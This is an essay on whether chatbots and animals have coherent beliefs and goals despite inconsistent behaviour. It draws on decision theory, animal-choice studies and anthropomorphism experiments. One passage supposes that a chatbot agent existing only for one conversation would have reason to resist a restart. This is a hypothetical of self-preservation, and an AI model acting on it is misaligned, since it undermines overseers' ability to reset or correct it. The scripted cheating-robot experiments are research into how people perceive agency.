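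Random choice can also come from stable values. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to its value to them. If tea is worth 9 to someone, coffee 6 and water 4, they pick tea over coffee with probability 9/15 = 0.6, coffee over water with probability 6/10 = 0.6, and tea over water with probability 9/13, or about 0.69. If asked once about each pair, they will give answers that form a cycle about 22% of the time, compared with 28% for the model above.

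One observed cycle is therefore very weak evidence. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to repeat the questions often enough to estimate the probability of each answer. Luce's chooser prefers tea to water most of the time, while the model in the example prefers water to tea, and no set of values fits the example model's pattern. Goldstein mentions choice models like Luce's in a footnote but does not pursue them. They weaken his claim that sampling leaves no stable preference to find, because in some cases there would be one.

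### Separate prompts

In the examples so far, each question begins a new conversation. If one conversation contains all three questions, the model's earlier answers become part of its input. After answering 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday, a capable model can give nearly all its probability to the answer 70% for "Monday or Tuesday". Goldstein agrees that nothing in the design of language models prevents coherence in this case.

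The result may still be poor, because the order of the questions could decide what the chatbot says about Tuesday. If it has answered "no" to Monday and "no" to Tuesday, the consistent answer to "Monday or Tuesday?" is "no", although in a fresh conversation it would say "yes" with probability 0.8. If the user asks "Monday or Tuesday?" first, the chatbot will probably say "yes", and if it then says "no" to Monday, it has to say "yes" to Tuesday to stay consistent.

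Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, a policy of sticking to earlier decisions even when one now prefers something else. A person with cyclical preferences might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. If they are resolute and have already chosen tea over coffee and coffee over water, they will keep tea when offered water. This protects them from the money pump, but it is unclear whether they have coherent preferences or only a rule that stops incoherent ones from harming them.

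### Uncertain probabilities and long reasoning

Goldstein gives two reasons to expect models to remain uncertain. Human text about any subject is varied, so a model that predicts it well must give several continuations a substantial probability. Training also penalises overconfident predictions. He sets aside, as irrelevant to his argument, the further training that developers give chatbots to produce answers people prefer. That training matters here because, if it keeps rewarding one answer, it can push that answer's probability close to one, however varied the original text was.

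He also considers a model that makes its answers consistent by giving up semantic coherence. It would settle on "no" for each day and also give "no" a probability of 1 for "Monday or Tuesday". Such a model would predict text badly, since people who expect the parcel on Monday also agree that it will come on Monday or Tuesday. It would also give bad advice to someone deciding whether to stay at home.

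Reasoning before the answer offers a better way out. The model can write down the three forecasts, average them and then reply "21%". If it does this reliably, it will give 21%, 25% and 46% in three separate conversations, and the Dutch book disappears. The probability of the final answer now depends on all the reasoning the model might write:

P(answer | question) = the sum, over every possible piece of reasoning, of P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question and reasoning)

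Reasoning makes answers consistent only to the extent that separate runs of reasoning reach the same conclusion. If half of them end in "30%" and half in "10%", the uncertainty that the proof requires returns. Smolin and Wilder's models showed this uncertainty when they reasoned repeatedly about the same case.

Memory weakens the assumption that prompts are separate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe current agents as starting each session with a blank slate, but some chatbots now save notes from one conversation and add them to the input of later ones. These notes would help a chatbot stay consistent if they recorded that it had already put Monday at 21%, but not if they recorded only that the user lives in Leeds.

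### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

A conversation can be coherent even when the model as a whole is not, so Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would be a single agent behind every conversation, with one set of beliefs and desires. An agent of the context would exist for only one conversation and form its views during it. His proof counts mainly against the agent of the model.

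A single agent behind every conversation would lose little when one ended, because the next would serve the same goals. But an agent that existed only in the present conversation could expect its successor to have different goals, so it would have a reason to resist a restart.

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires. One of their replies is that each session produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday need have no interest in the poetry discussed on Monday. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the different outputs, and that the model does not always say what it believes. This second reply could explain why a chatbot praises a policy to one user and criticises it to another. It explains opposite answers to the same prompt less well, because the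 user is the same in both runs.

In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein has since written that he and Harvey Lederman treat each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for one set for the whole model.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to show how little a chatbot may have settled on during a conversation. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object and, after failing to guess it, gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

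Suppose that, given the answers so far, the model will name a teaspoon with probability 0.5, a whisk with 0.3 and a corkscrew with 0.2. If we sample its last reply twice, it will name different objects with probability 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Both replies follow the same text and the same network calculations on that text. If those calculations had already determined that the object was a teaspoon, the model would have named it both times.

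Shanahan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the character that a chatbot presents. They describe a language model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency, and the characters can only role-play having them. They add that the difference between having them and role-playing them matters less once the role-play has real effects, such as when the model sends emails. Their paper concentrates on models that haven't had the further training that gives commercial chatbots a more settled persona.

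The game shows only that the chatbot had not chosen an object, not that it has no goals or beliefs. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a web version of the game for students, compares the game to one that the physicist John Wheeler described. His friends secretly agreed not to choose a word, and each of them only had to make sure that some word fit all the answers so far. There was no word to guess, although everyone who answered had a mind. The chatbot's case differs because the user asked it to choose an object, and a reply claiming that it had would be false.

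The fault is also easy to fix. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could write down the object in a hidden note or in code. Regenerating the last reply should then produce the same object each time, as long as the note stays in the input. A chatbot that reasons privately before it replies can do this if the program keeps the reasoning for later turns.

### Models, threads and personas

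In 2025, David Chalmers asked what LLM users are talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread. The hardware is an unlikely candidate because different machines may produce successive replies in one conversation, and each machine also works on other people's conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which persists while a customer shops even though machines in several places maintain it.

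In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads, which the memory of a conversation holds together. He calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it really does. Chalmers thinks a consistent core is enough to attribute many quasi-beliefs to an inconsistent system, though on some subjects the system may be too inconsistent to have any.

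Congdon objects that this account focuses on the machinery and leaves out what it is like to talk to the system. Users often feel that they are dealing with a particular character, and that character may not correspond to a single thread. If someone asks a chatbot to write a debate between a landlord and a tenant, one thread contains two personas, and their disagreement doesn't make either one inconsistent. A company may also train its models to present the same assistant in millions of threads. If that assistant is the agent, conflicts between those threads are inconsistencies in a single agent.

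### When two conversations disagree

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a sentence needs a comma and tells another that it doesn't. If the agent is the same in both conversations, it has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own agent, the two agents have disagreed, as two copy editors might, and neither has been inconsistent.

In an invented example, an observer starts with a 30% probability that a single agent with a settled view is behind both conversations, 30% that there is a separate agent in each, and 40% that there is no agent at all. A single agent with a settled view would give opposite answers 5% of the time. Under each of the other two hypotheses, the answers are independent and each has a 60% chance of being "yes", so they conflict 48% of the time. After the observer sees conflicting answers, the probability of a single agent falls to about 4%, while separate agents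 rise to 41% and no agent to 55%. The overall probability of agency falls from 60% to 45%, entirely because a single agent has become less likely. The odds of separate agents against no agent remain three to four.

Conflict between conversations therefore can't refute the view that each conversation has its own agent, and it can't favour that view over the view that there is no agent. Evidence for that would have to come from within conversations, where an agent should stick to what it has said unless it learns something new, and its earlier statements should guide what it does next. A conversation with only one reply gives almost no chance to check this.

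Regenerated replies that differ are only sometimes inconsistent, because the two versions of the conversation share everything up to the point where they separate. If one version recommends Lisbon and the other Porto, they may have made different choices after that point. But if the chatbot said earlier that it had already picked a city, the replies conflict over something in their shared past, and an agent identified with that conversation would have to account for both replies.

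Some of a chatbot's apparent beliefs may also belong to the model, and others only to individual conversations. If a chatbot says in every conversation that Paris is the capital of France, that stability belongs to the model, since no single conversation produced it. If it favours the comma in six conversations out of ten, any belief about the comma belongs to the individual conversation, and perhaps doesn't exist until the chatbot has answered.

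## Variable behaviour in animals and people

The likeness claim assumes that inconsistency is characteristic of living minds. Biologists find plenty of it in animals, and some joke about a "Harvard Law of Animal Behavior", which holds that an animal in a carefully controlled experiment will do as it pleases. But an animal's behaviour can vary because its neurons are noisy, because its situation has changed, or because it follows a rule that leads to conflicting choices. These explanations have different implications for whether the animal has goals.

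### Fruit flies in an empty arena

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, investigated whether a fly's unpredictable turns are just noise. They glued each fruit fly to a small hook and measured its attempts to turn as it flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside a lit cylinder. One group of 13 flies saw only a blank white wall that never moved. Two other groups of 13 could rotate the wall by trying to turn. One group's wall had a single black stripe, and the other's had an even pattern. The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sudden turns, although nothing they could see had changed.

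The researchers measured the intervals between turns and tried to reproduce them with a series of random processes. In the simplest, a turn is equally likely at every moment, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. This process produced too few long intervals. A process whose rate also drifts at random produced enough, but it could not account for the order of the flies' intervals. When the researchers shuffled a fly's intervals, a statistic that depends on their order usually changed, whereas shuffling the intervals from the random process made no significant difference. The length of a fly's intervals therefore depended partly on earlier ones. In a chain of random processes, each controlling the rate of the next, intervals also depended on earlier ones, but significantly less than in the flies.

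Maye and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to part of each flight and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, gave better forecasts. The researchers concluded that noise could not be the only source of the turns. They think a mechanism in the fly's brain initiates turns by deterministic rules, but is so sensitive to its starting state that nobody can predict exactly what it will do. They regard this as genuine spontaneity.

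The experiment is good evidence that the flies' behaviour is not pure noise, but weaker evidence for the kind of spontaneity that matters to agency, because a program without goals can produce a similar pattern. The researchers compared the flies with a computer program in which one generator activated two others to produce left and right turns. When they made the program unstable, it showed a nonlinear pattern like the flies', although its turns no longer looked like a fly's.

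A fly's steadiness is better evidence of its goals than its variability is. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports that tethered flies walking on air-cushioned balls kept a preferred heading for days to weeks. A fly that does this is steering towards an outcome, even if its individual turns are irregular.

### Gambles that form a cycle

The best-known experiment on inconsistent human preferences is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used a series of five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, each offering a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that small differences were easy to ignore. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series,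 and the better chance when they were far apart.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. The first student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight students had cyclical preferences, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them.

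In an interview afterwards, the fourth student explained that he took the higher payoff when the chances were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, and the student said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. His choices conflicted because he followed a rule consistently, not because they varied at random. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted most of them.

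### Cycles produced by chance

Chance can also produce cycles. Suppose someone chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and C over A with probability 0.4, and that the three choices are independent. The probability of a cycle is the sum of the probabilities of its two directions:

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, and each choice is independent of the others. Then 24% of their sets of three choices will form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A person with two moods could have these probabilities. In the first mood, which they are in 60% of the time, they rank the options A, B, C, and in the second they rank them C, B, A. Both rankings are transitive, so the cycles appear only because the person's mood can change between questions. Someone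 who chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles 25% of the time, so counting cycles hardly distinguishes this person from someone choosing at random.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's majority rule has a similar flaw. They imagine a student whose adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, which gives her three rankings of the places:

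- Monday: A, B, C
- Wednesday: B, C, A
- Friday: C, A, B

If the student offers her a choice of two places each time, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Under the majority rule her preferences are cyclical, but on any given day she ranks the places by distance. The cyclical drink preferences in the previous section have the same structure.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person could have had a transitive ranking at every moment, even if it changed from one moment to the next. For any three options, the probabilities would then have to satisfy this condition:

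P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a transitive person also prefers A to C. If the person chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain their choices.

Tversky's first student breaks this condition for gambles *a*, *d* and *e*, where 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, the observed percentages can easily differ from the underlying probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the conditions together and found that sampling error could explain this student's results (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students broke at least one condition, but the violations were clearly significant for only one student and borderline for a second.

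They then ran their own experiment with 18 students, not selected for inconsistency, and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of results, two significantly violated the conditions, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about three such violations at the 5% level. On one set of gambles, another student's choices formed cycles in 49 out of 200 triples and still satisfied every condition.

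That student's rate of 24.5% is almost exactly what coin tosses would give. Coin tosses would also pass the test easily, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. The researchers had tried to discourage random choice by including some pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. Even so, passing shows only that someone's choices are compatible with transitive preferences, and a system with no preferences could also pass.

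Their conclusion that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences remains disputed. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications using models of how people compare chances and prizes. They used some of the participants' choices to predict who would be intransitive, and an intransitive model fitted best for two thirds of the participants they could make predictions about. For four of Tversky's students, however, transitive and intransitive models both fitted acceptably. Some people probably have cyclical preferences among gambles designed to elicit them, but this is far from showing that cycles are typical of human choice.

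### Bees, jays and slime moulds

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, and C to D, but D to A. Shafir argued that these bees could not have been giving each flower a fixed value and must have compared the flowers one feature at a time, much as the students in Tversky's study compared gambles. The choices of the other 12 were compatible with either method.

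Three bees out of 15 is a small basis for a claim about the species. Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise the statistics, because Shafir looked for one particular cycle and tested the pairs separately. Each extra test adds a chance of finding a preference that isn't there.

Grey jays provide stronger evidence of intransitivity. In Waite (2001), 12 birds chose between food rewards that differed in size and in how far into a tube the birds had to go to get them. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their own, stricter test to the results, four birds still violated transitivity significantly. If all 12 had transitive rankings and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, four or more would fail the test only about 0.2% of the time. Bateson (2002) found no overall evidence of intransitivity in starlings, although their preference for their favourite option over the next best became stronger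 when a third option was available.

Adding a third option can also affect the choices of an organism with no brain. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that spreads out in search of food. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether its choices depend on which other options are available. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose a good food over a less good one much more often when the researchers added a third food that was worse than both.

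When adding a third food makes an animal choose one of the first two more often, its choices are inconsistent with giving each food a fixed value. If the values were fixed, the third food might draw some choices away from the other two, but it would not make either of them more popular. Economists call this kind of effect irrational, and people show it too when a third product changes how they see the first two.

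The slime mould's choices depend on positive feedback, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. As more of the organism moves towards a food source, more of the rest follows, so a small early advantage can grow into a decision. The slime mould has no brain, so this kind of irrationality does not require one. The same paper notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which contain many brains, can sometimes avoid it when choosing a nest.

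### Patterns across situations

Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) studied children with behavioural difficulties at a residential summer camp. Over six weeks, camp staff observed each child for more than 150 hours on average. They recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression and compliance in five situations: when another child provoked the child or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child.

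Most children are more aggressive when someone provokes them than when someone praises them, so the researchers first subtracted what was usual for each situation. This left a profile of the situations in which each child was more or less aggressive than other children. They then split the observations of each child into two sets and compared the resulting profiles. The two profiles tended to match, although far from perfectly, and more closely for some kinds of behaviour than for others.

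An average can hide how a child's behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose staff record two children, each in equal numbers of encounters with other children and with adults, and each child is aggressive in 20% of encounters overall. The first is aggressive in 35% of encounters with children and 5% of those with adults, and the reverse is true of the second. Both seem erratic to someone who ignores the situation, but someone who knows the pattern can predict which child is more likely to react badly to a warning from an adult. Shoda and colleagues call such patterns if-then profiles, and researchers can look for similar ones in an AI system.

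We still can't tell from a stable profile what produces it. A child might lash out at adults because he believes they are unfair, or because he has formed a habit. Either way, his behaviour varies in a pattern characteristic of him, as we would expect from a person with settled beliefs and goals.

Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, tested fruit flies repeatedly to look for lasting differences between them. About 70% of a group walked into the bright arm of a maze and 30% into the dark arm. This could happen because seven flies in ten always prefer light, or because every fly has a 70% chance of choosing it. A single test of each fly cannot distinguish these explanations. In a second test, the flies that chose the dark would all choose it again if the first explanation were right, whereas 70% of them would choose the light if the second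 were. Steymans and colleagues retested both subgroups and concluded that individual character and spontaneity each contribute to the choice.

### Why organisms vary their behaviour

Variation can help an organism explore. An animal that always returns to the best food source it knows will never discover a better one. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a player must learn which of two slot machines pays more while losing as little as possible on the worse one. The slime moulds compared the options by combining information from repeated samples. Maye and colleagues suggest that their flies' irregular turns may also be a way of searching. Many short flights mixed with a few very long ones can be an efficient way to find scarce, widely scattered food.

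Unpredictability also helps animals evade pursuers. A male housefly chasing a female copies her turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds, and if he could predict them he could take a short cut. Suppose an animal can dodge left or right, and a hunter catches it by guessing correctly. If the animal always dodges left, the hunter will soon catch it every time, but if it picks a side at random with equal odds, the hunter will succeed in only half of the attempts on average. The animal's goal is always to escape, and it does that best by behaving inconsistently.

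Some randomness benefits a family line even though it is costly for the average individual. *To maximize or randomize?* describes a model of this by Brennan and Lo. In an invented example of the kind they consider, birds nest either in a valley or on a hill. In dry years, which make up 75% of the total, each valley nest produces three young and the hill nests fail. In wet years the reverse happens. A bird in the valley can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 young, against 0.75 on the hill, so the valley seems the obvious choice. But a family whose members all nest there will die out in the first wet year. If a fraction f of the family nests in the valley, its long-run growth per generation is:

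3 × f^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25

This is highest when f = 0.75, which gives a growth factor of about 1.7. A family can achieve this if each bird independently chooses the valley with probability 0.75. The birds would then make different choices in identical circumstances, and natural selection would favour this variation.

Some variation in behaviour does not help the animal. Neurons and synapses can respond differently to the same input, partly because the numbers of molecules in a cell fluctuate at random. Nervous systems must compensate for this to work reliably. Maye and colleagues expect noise to explain most of the variation in tightly constrained behaviour, such as a male fly's pursuit, but little of the variation in behaviour where the animal benefits from being unpredictable.

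### When a cycle is the best policy

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that even intransitive choices can be the best way to gather food. In their model, an animal gets as much food as it can per unit of time. A food source it passes over may soon disappear, a better one may soon return, and what is available now can indicate what will be available shortly.

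A simplified example shows how this can produce a cycle. A bird comes across two of the following three items at a time, and it will find nothing else for the next ten minutes:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Beetle | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Moth | 6 | 2 | 1 |

If the bird finds a worm and a beetle, whichever it leaves will escape while it eats the other, so it should take the worm for 10 units of energy. If it finds a beetle and a moth, the one it leaves will also escape, so it should take the beetle for 8. But if it finds a moth and a worm, it can eat the moth in two minutes and then catch the worm, for a total of 16. Taking the worm first would give it only 10. The bird therefore gets the most energy by choosing the worm over the beetle, the beetle over the moth, and the moth over the worm.

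The cycle disappears once we describe the bird's actual options. It prefers 16 units to 10, 10 to 8, and 8 to 6, which is transitive. Its choices looked incoherent only because the observer recorded the first item it ate and ignored what happened next.

Like fragmented beliefs, unseen features of the situation could be used to explain away any conflicting choice, so a good explanation also has to predict what will happen when the situation changes. If an experimenter pins down the worm so that it can't escape, the bird should take the beetle first and eat the worm afterwards, for a total of 18. If the bird still chose the worm first after having time to learn about the change, that would count against the explanation.

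Experiments with starlings support explanations of this type. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered the birds two options with different chances of food after a delay. The option with the lower chance included a signal, straight after the choice, that showed whether food was coming. The birds strongly preferred this option, although it gave them less food and they could not use the information. The preference disappeared when the signal came only just before the outcome. In the wild, early information would have been valuable, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase and start another.

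An animal's condition can affect its choices as much as its surroundings do. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik attribute some apparently irrational choices to differences in the animals' internal state. A hungry bird and a well-fed one may reasonably choose differently, so researchers who test the same bird in both conditions may mistake a change in its needs for a contradiction in its preferences.

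### From variation to agency

These studies don't support the idea that inconsistency is a distinctive mark of a mind. A slime mould has no neurons, yet its ranking of foods changes with which other foods are on offer. The voltage across a resistor fluctuates at random even when nothing in the circuit changes. Engineers can program a robot to vary its timing as people do, without giving it any new goal.

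A defender of the likeness claim could reply that a slime mould is a very simple agent. Reid and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since the organism sampled two food sources and used what it found to choose between them. But, as with Turing's fallible machine, the evidence for agency comes from the organism's successes, not its mistakes. Positive feedback could have produced its irrational response to a third food whether or not it had a goal.

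The instability claim also fails as a general rule. The dodging animal, the nesting birds and the bird with the moth all behave inconsistently by some measure, but in each case the behaviour serves a stable end. Varying actions alone therefore don't show that a system has no goal.

Variation is more informative about agency if it increases when it would be useful and decreases when it would do harm. An animal that dodges unpredictably when chased but otherwise walks straight home is using its variability for a purpose. A resistor's noise increases with temperature, whether or not this is useful. In a chatbot, the developer or user usually sets the sampling temperature, and the random draw works the same way for a poem as for a dose of medicine. The network can still spread its probabilities widely over possible first lines and narrowly over possible doses, so any sign of purpose would have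 to be in those probabilities, not in the draw.

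## Experiments on when observers see a mind in variable behaviour

People often treat variable behaviour as a sign of a mind, though it may be a poor one. The owner of an unreliable computer may say that it has a mind of its own, which people don't usually say about a reliable one. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit non-human things with human characteristics such as intentions and emotions.

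Experiments on anthropomorphism measure what observers think, or at least what they are willing to say. Observers' impressions are evidence about whether a thing has a mind only if people are more likely to see minds where minds exist. In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how a gadget or robot would behave, so we can compare observers' impressions of the behaviour with what produced it.

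### The wish to understand and control

*On seeing human* (2007) traces anthropomorphism to three causes: people know a lot about people and apply that knowledge to other things, they want company, and they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. Psychologists call the third cause effectance motivation. An unpredictable machine frustrates this motivation, so its owner may explain its behaviour by what it wants or intends, as people explain one another.

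Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested this explanation in six studies. They began by asking students about their computers. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). The malfunctions may not be the cause, since students who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and anthropomorphise them more.

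The researchers varied the descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets and asked 32 people to rate them. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half the participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The other half read only that it would do one or the other. Each participant saw 15 gadgets with a predictable description and 15 with an unpredictable one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much each gadget seemed to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not rating those gadgets higher on everything.

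Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly denied that the gadgets had minds, though a little less firmly for the unpredictable ones. The descriptions also varied the owner's control along with predictability, since only the owner of the predictable Clocky can choose what it does. We don't know how participants would have rated a clock that always ran away regardless of its owner's settings, which would be predictable but outside the owner's control.

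People who say a gadget has "a mind of its own" may be speaking figuratively. To test this, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated, from 1 to 5, how much similar gadgets had a mind of their own. The average was 2.73 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.58 for predictable ones. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, was more active when people rated the unpredictable gadgets. This area is often active when people think about what someone else is thinking. The researchers found no extra activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to unpredictability or to the movement of living things.

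The researchers took this as a sign that participants were thinking about the gadgets somewhat as they think about people. The inference is uncertain because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same brain area is also involved in processing rewards and noticing that a prediction has failed. The scans are evidence only about the participants, since Clocky was the same clock under both descriptions.

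One result goes against a simple version of the likeness claim, that an erratic gadget might remind people of a human because they think of humans as erratic. Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people whether predictable movement or movement that could go one of two ways at random is more typical of a human. Twenty-four chose predictable movement. Opinion was about evenly divided on which kind of movement in a technological device would remind people more of a human.

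Another study varied the observers' motives while keeping the machine's behaviour the same. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the robot had finished its action. Some participants had to predict the ending and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. They rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.65 among participants who had nothing to predict. Everyone rated R1 before seeing the endings, so both groups had seen the same behaviour. The paid group also gave slightly higher ratings for qualities such as strength and usefulness, and the study could not show that the effect was specific to minds.

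Seeing a mind in something also seems to satisfy the wish to understand and predict it, which is what prompts people to see one. In the last study, 42 people watched a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They described two of them in human terms and two as a behaviourist would. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. The researchers did not check whether those predictions would have been more accurate. Dennett holds that successful predictions justify treating a system as a rational agent, but people can feel that they understand a system without predicting it successfully.

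### A robot that answered at random

Another of the six studies resembles questioning a chatbot. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum sat at a computer and put ten yes-or-no questions of their own to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The program's answers did not depend on the questions. Some visitors got five "yes" and five "no" answers in random order, others got eight "yes" and two "no", and the rest got two "yes" and eight "no".

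Visitors then rated Asimo's mind on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 1.87 when its answers were evenly mixed, 1.57 when they were mostly "yes" and 1.26 when they were mostly "no". The rating for mixed answers was significantly higher than for the other two conditions taken together, but its lead over mostly "yes" answers alone could be due to chance.

No version had more information about the right answers than another. If "yes" was the right answer to half of a visitor's questions, the version that said "yes" eight times out of ten would on average get 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of them right, and so would the other two versions. Yet visitors saw the most mind in the version with the most mixed answers.

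Waytz and colleagues attribute this to the wish to make sense of an unpredictable robot. Another possibility is that visitors responded to the robot's apparent sensitivity to the questions. A robot that says "yes" to nearly everything soon seems not to be listening, whereas one that gives a mixture of answers seems to be considering each question. Such sensitivity is a reasonable thing to look for, and ten questions were too few for visitors to discover that it was missing. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the mixed answers were both harder to predict and more like real answers.

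### Variation or motive

Experiments on cheating robots give better evidence of what observers respond to. Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a robot built to resemble an infant. Nico followed the rules with one group of players. With a second group, it announced that it had won in three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third group, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

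According to Hart's teaching slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, players were bored when the robot played fairly, thought it was malfunctioning when it made a false announcement, and thought it was cheating when it changed its hand. Players who saw the hand change also attributed more agency to the robot. The robot departed from normal play in three of 20 rounds in each of the last two groups, so the number of departures can't explain the difference. A wrong announcement could easily be a scoring error, but changing scissors to rock after seeing the other player's scissors is hard to explain except as an attempt to win.

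*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Litoiu and colleagues (2015) tested the role of winning more directly. The robot cheated to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. Players were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other case. If irregular behaviour were enough to produce this impression, cheating to lose, which is arguably more surprising than cheating to win, should have produced it just as often.

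Litoiu and colleagues suggested that people evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues discuss two other explanations. People might look for someone to blame when something bad happens to them, and only cheating to win makes the player lose. Or any breach of a social norm might suggest a mind, and cheating is one such breach. For example, custom is enough to explain why a man puts his rubbish in a bin, but if he drops it in the street, we are more likely to look for an explanation in his attitudes.

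Yasuda and colleagues tested the explanation from norms by having 80 people, 20 in each of four conditions, play 30 rounds each against a small humanoid robot called NAO. Depending on the condition, the robot responded to its first two losses between rounds 11 and 20 by changing its gesture and claiming the win, swearing, insulting the player, or saying that it needed to stretch its hand. The stretching condition served as the comparison because stretching breaks no norm.

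All three breaches produced more visible emotion than the stretching. Swearing and insults mostly amused the players, while cheating more often made them angry, confused or surprised. The researchers also counted what players said to the robot and calculated the share that came in the two special rounds. If players had talked equally in every round, that share would have been 2 out of 30, or 6.7%. The actual share was 6.5% when the robot stretched, 10% when it swore, 15% when it insulted them and 35% when it cheated.

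However, people may talk to a machine without seeing a mind in it. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people said they scolded their computers and 73% said they swore at them. Players' written answers after the game are a better measure. Two coders, who didn't know which condition each player had been in, judged that the answers described the robot as an agent significantly more often after cheating than after stretching. The differences between cheating and the other two breaches were not significant, so the experiment supports the idea that cheating suggests an agent but doesn't show whether it does so more strongly than an insult.

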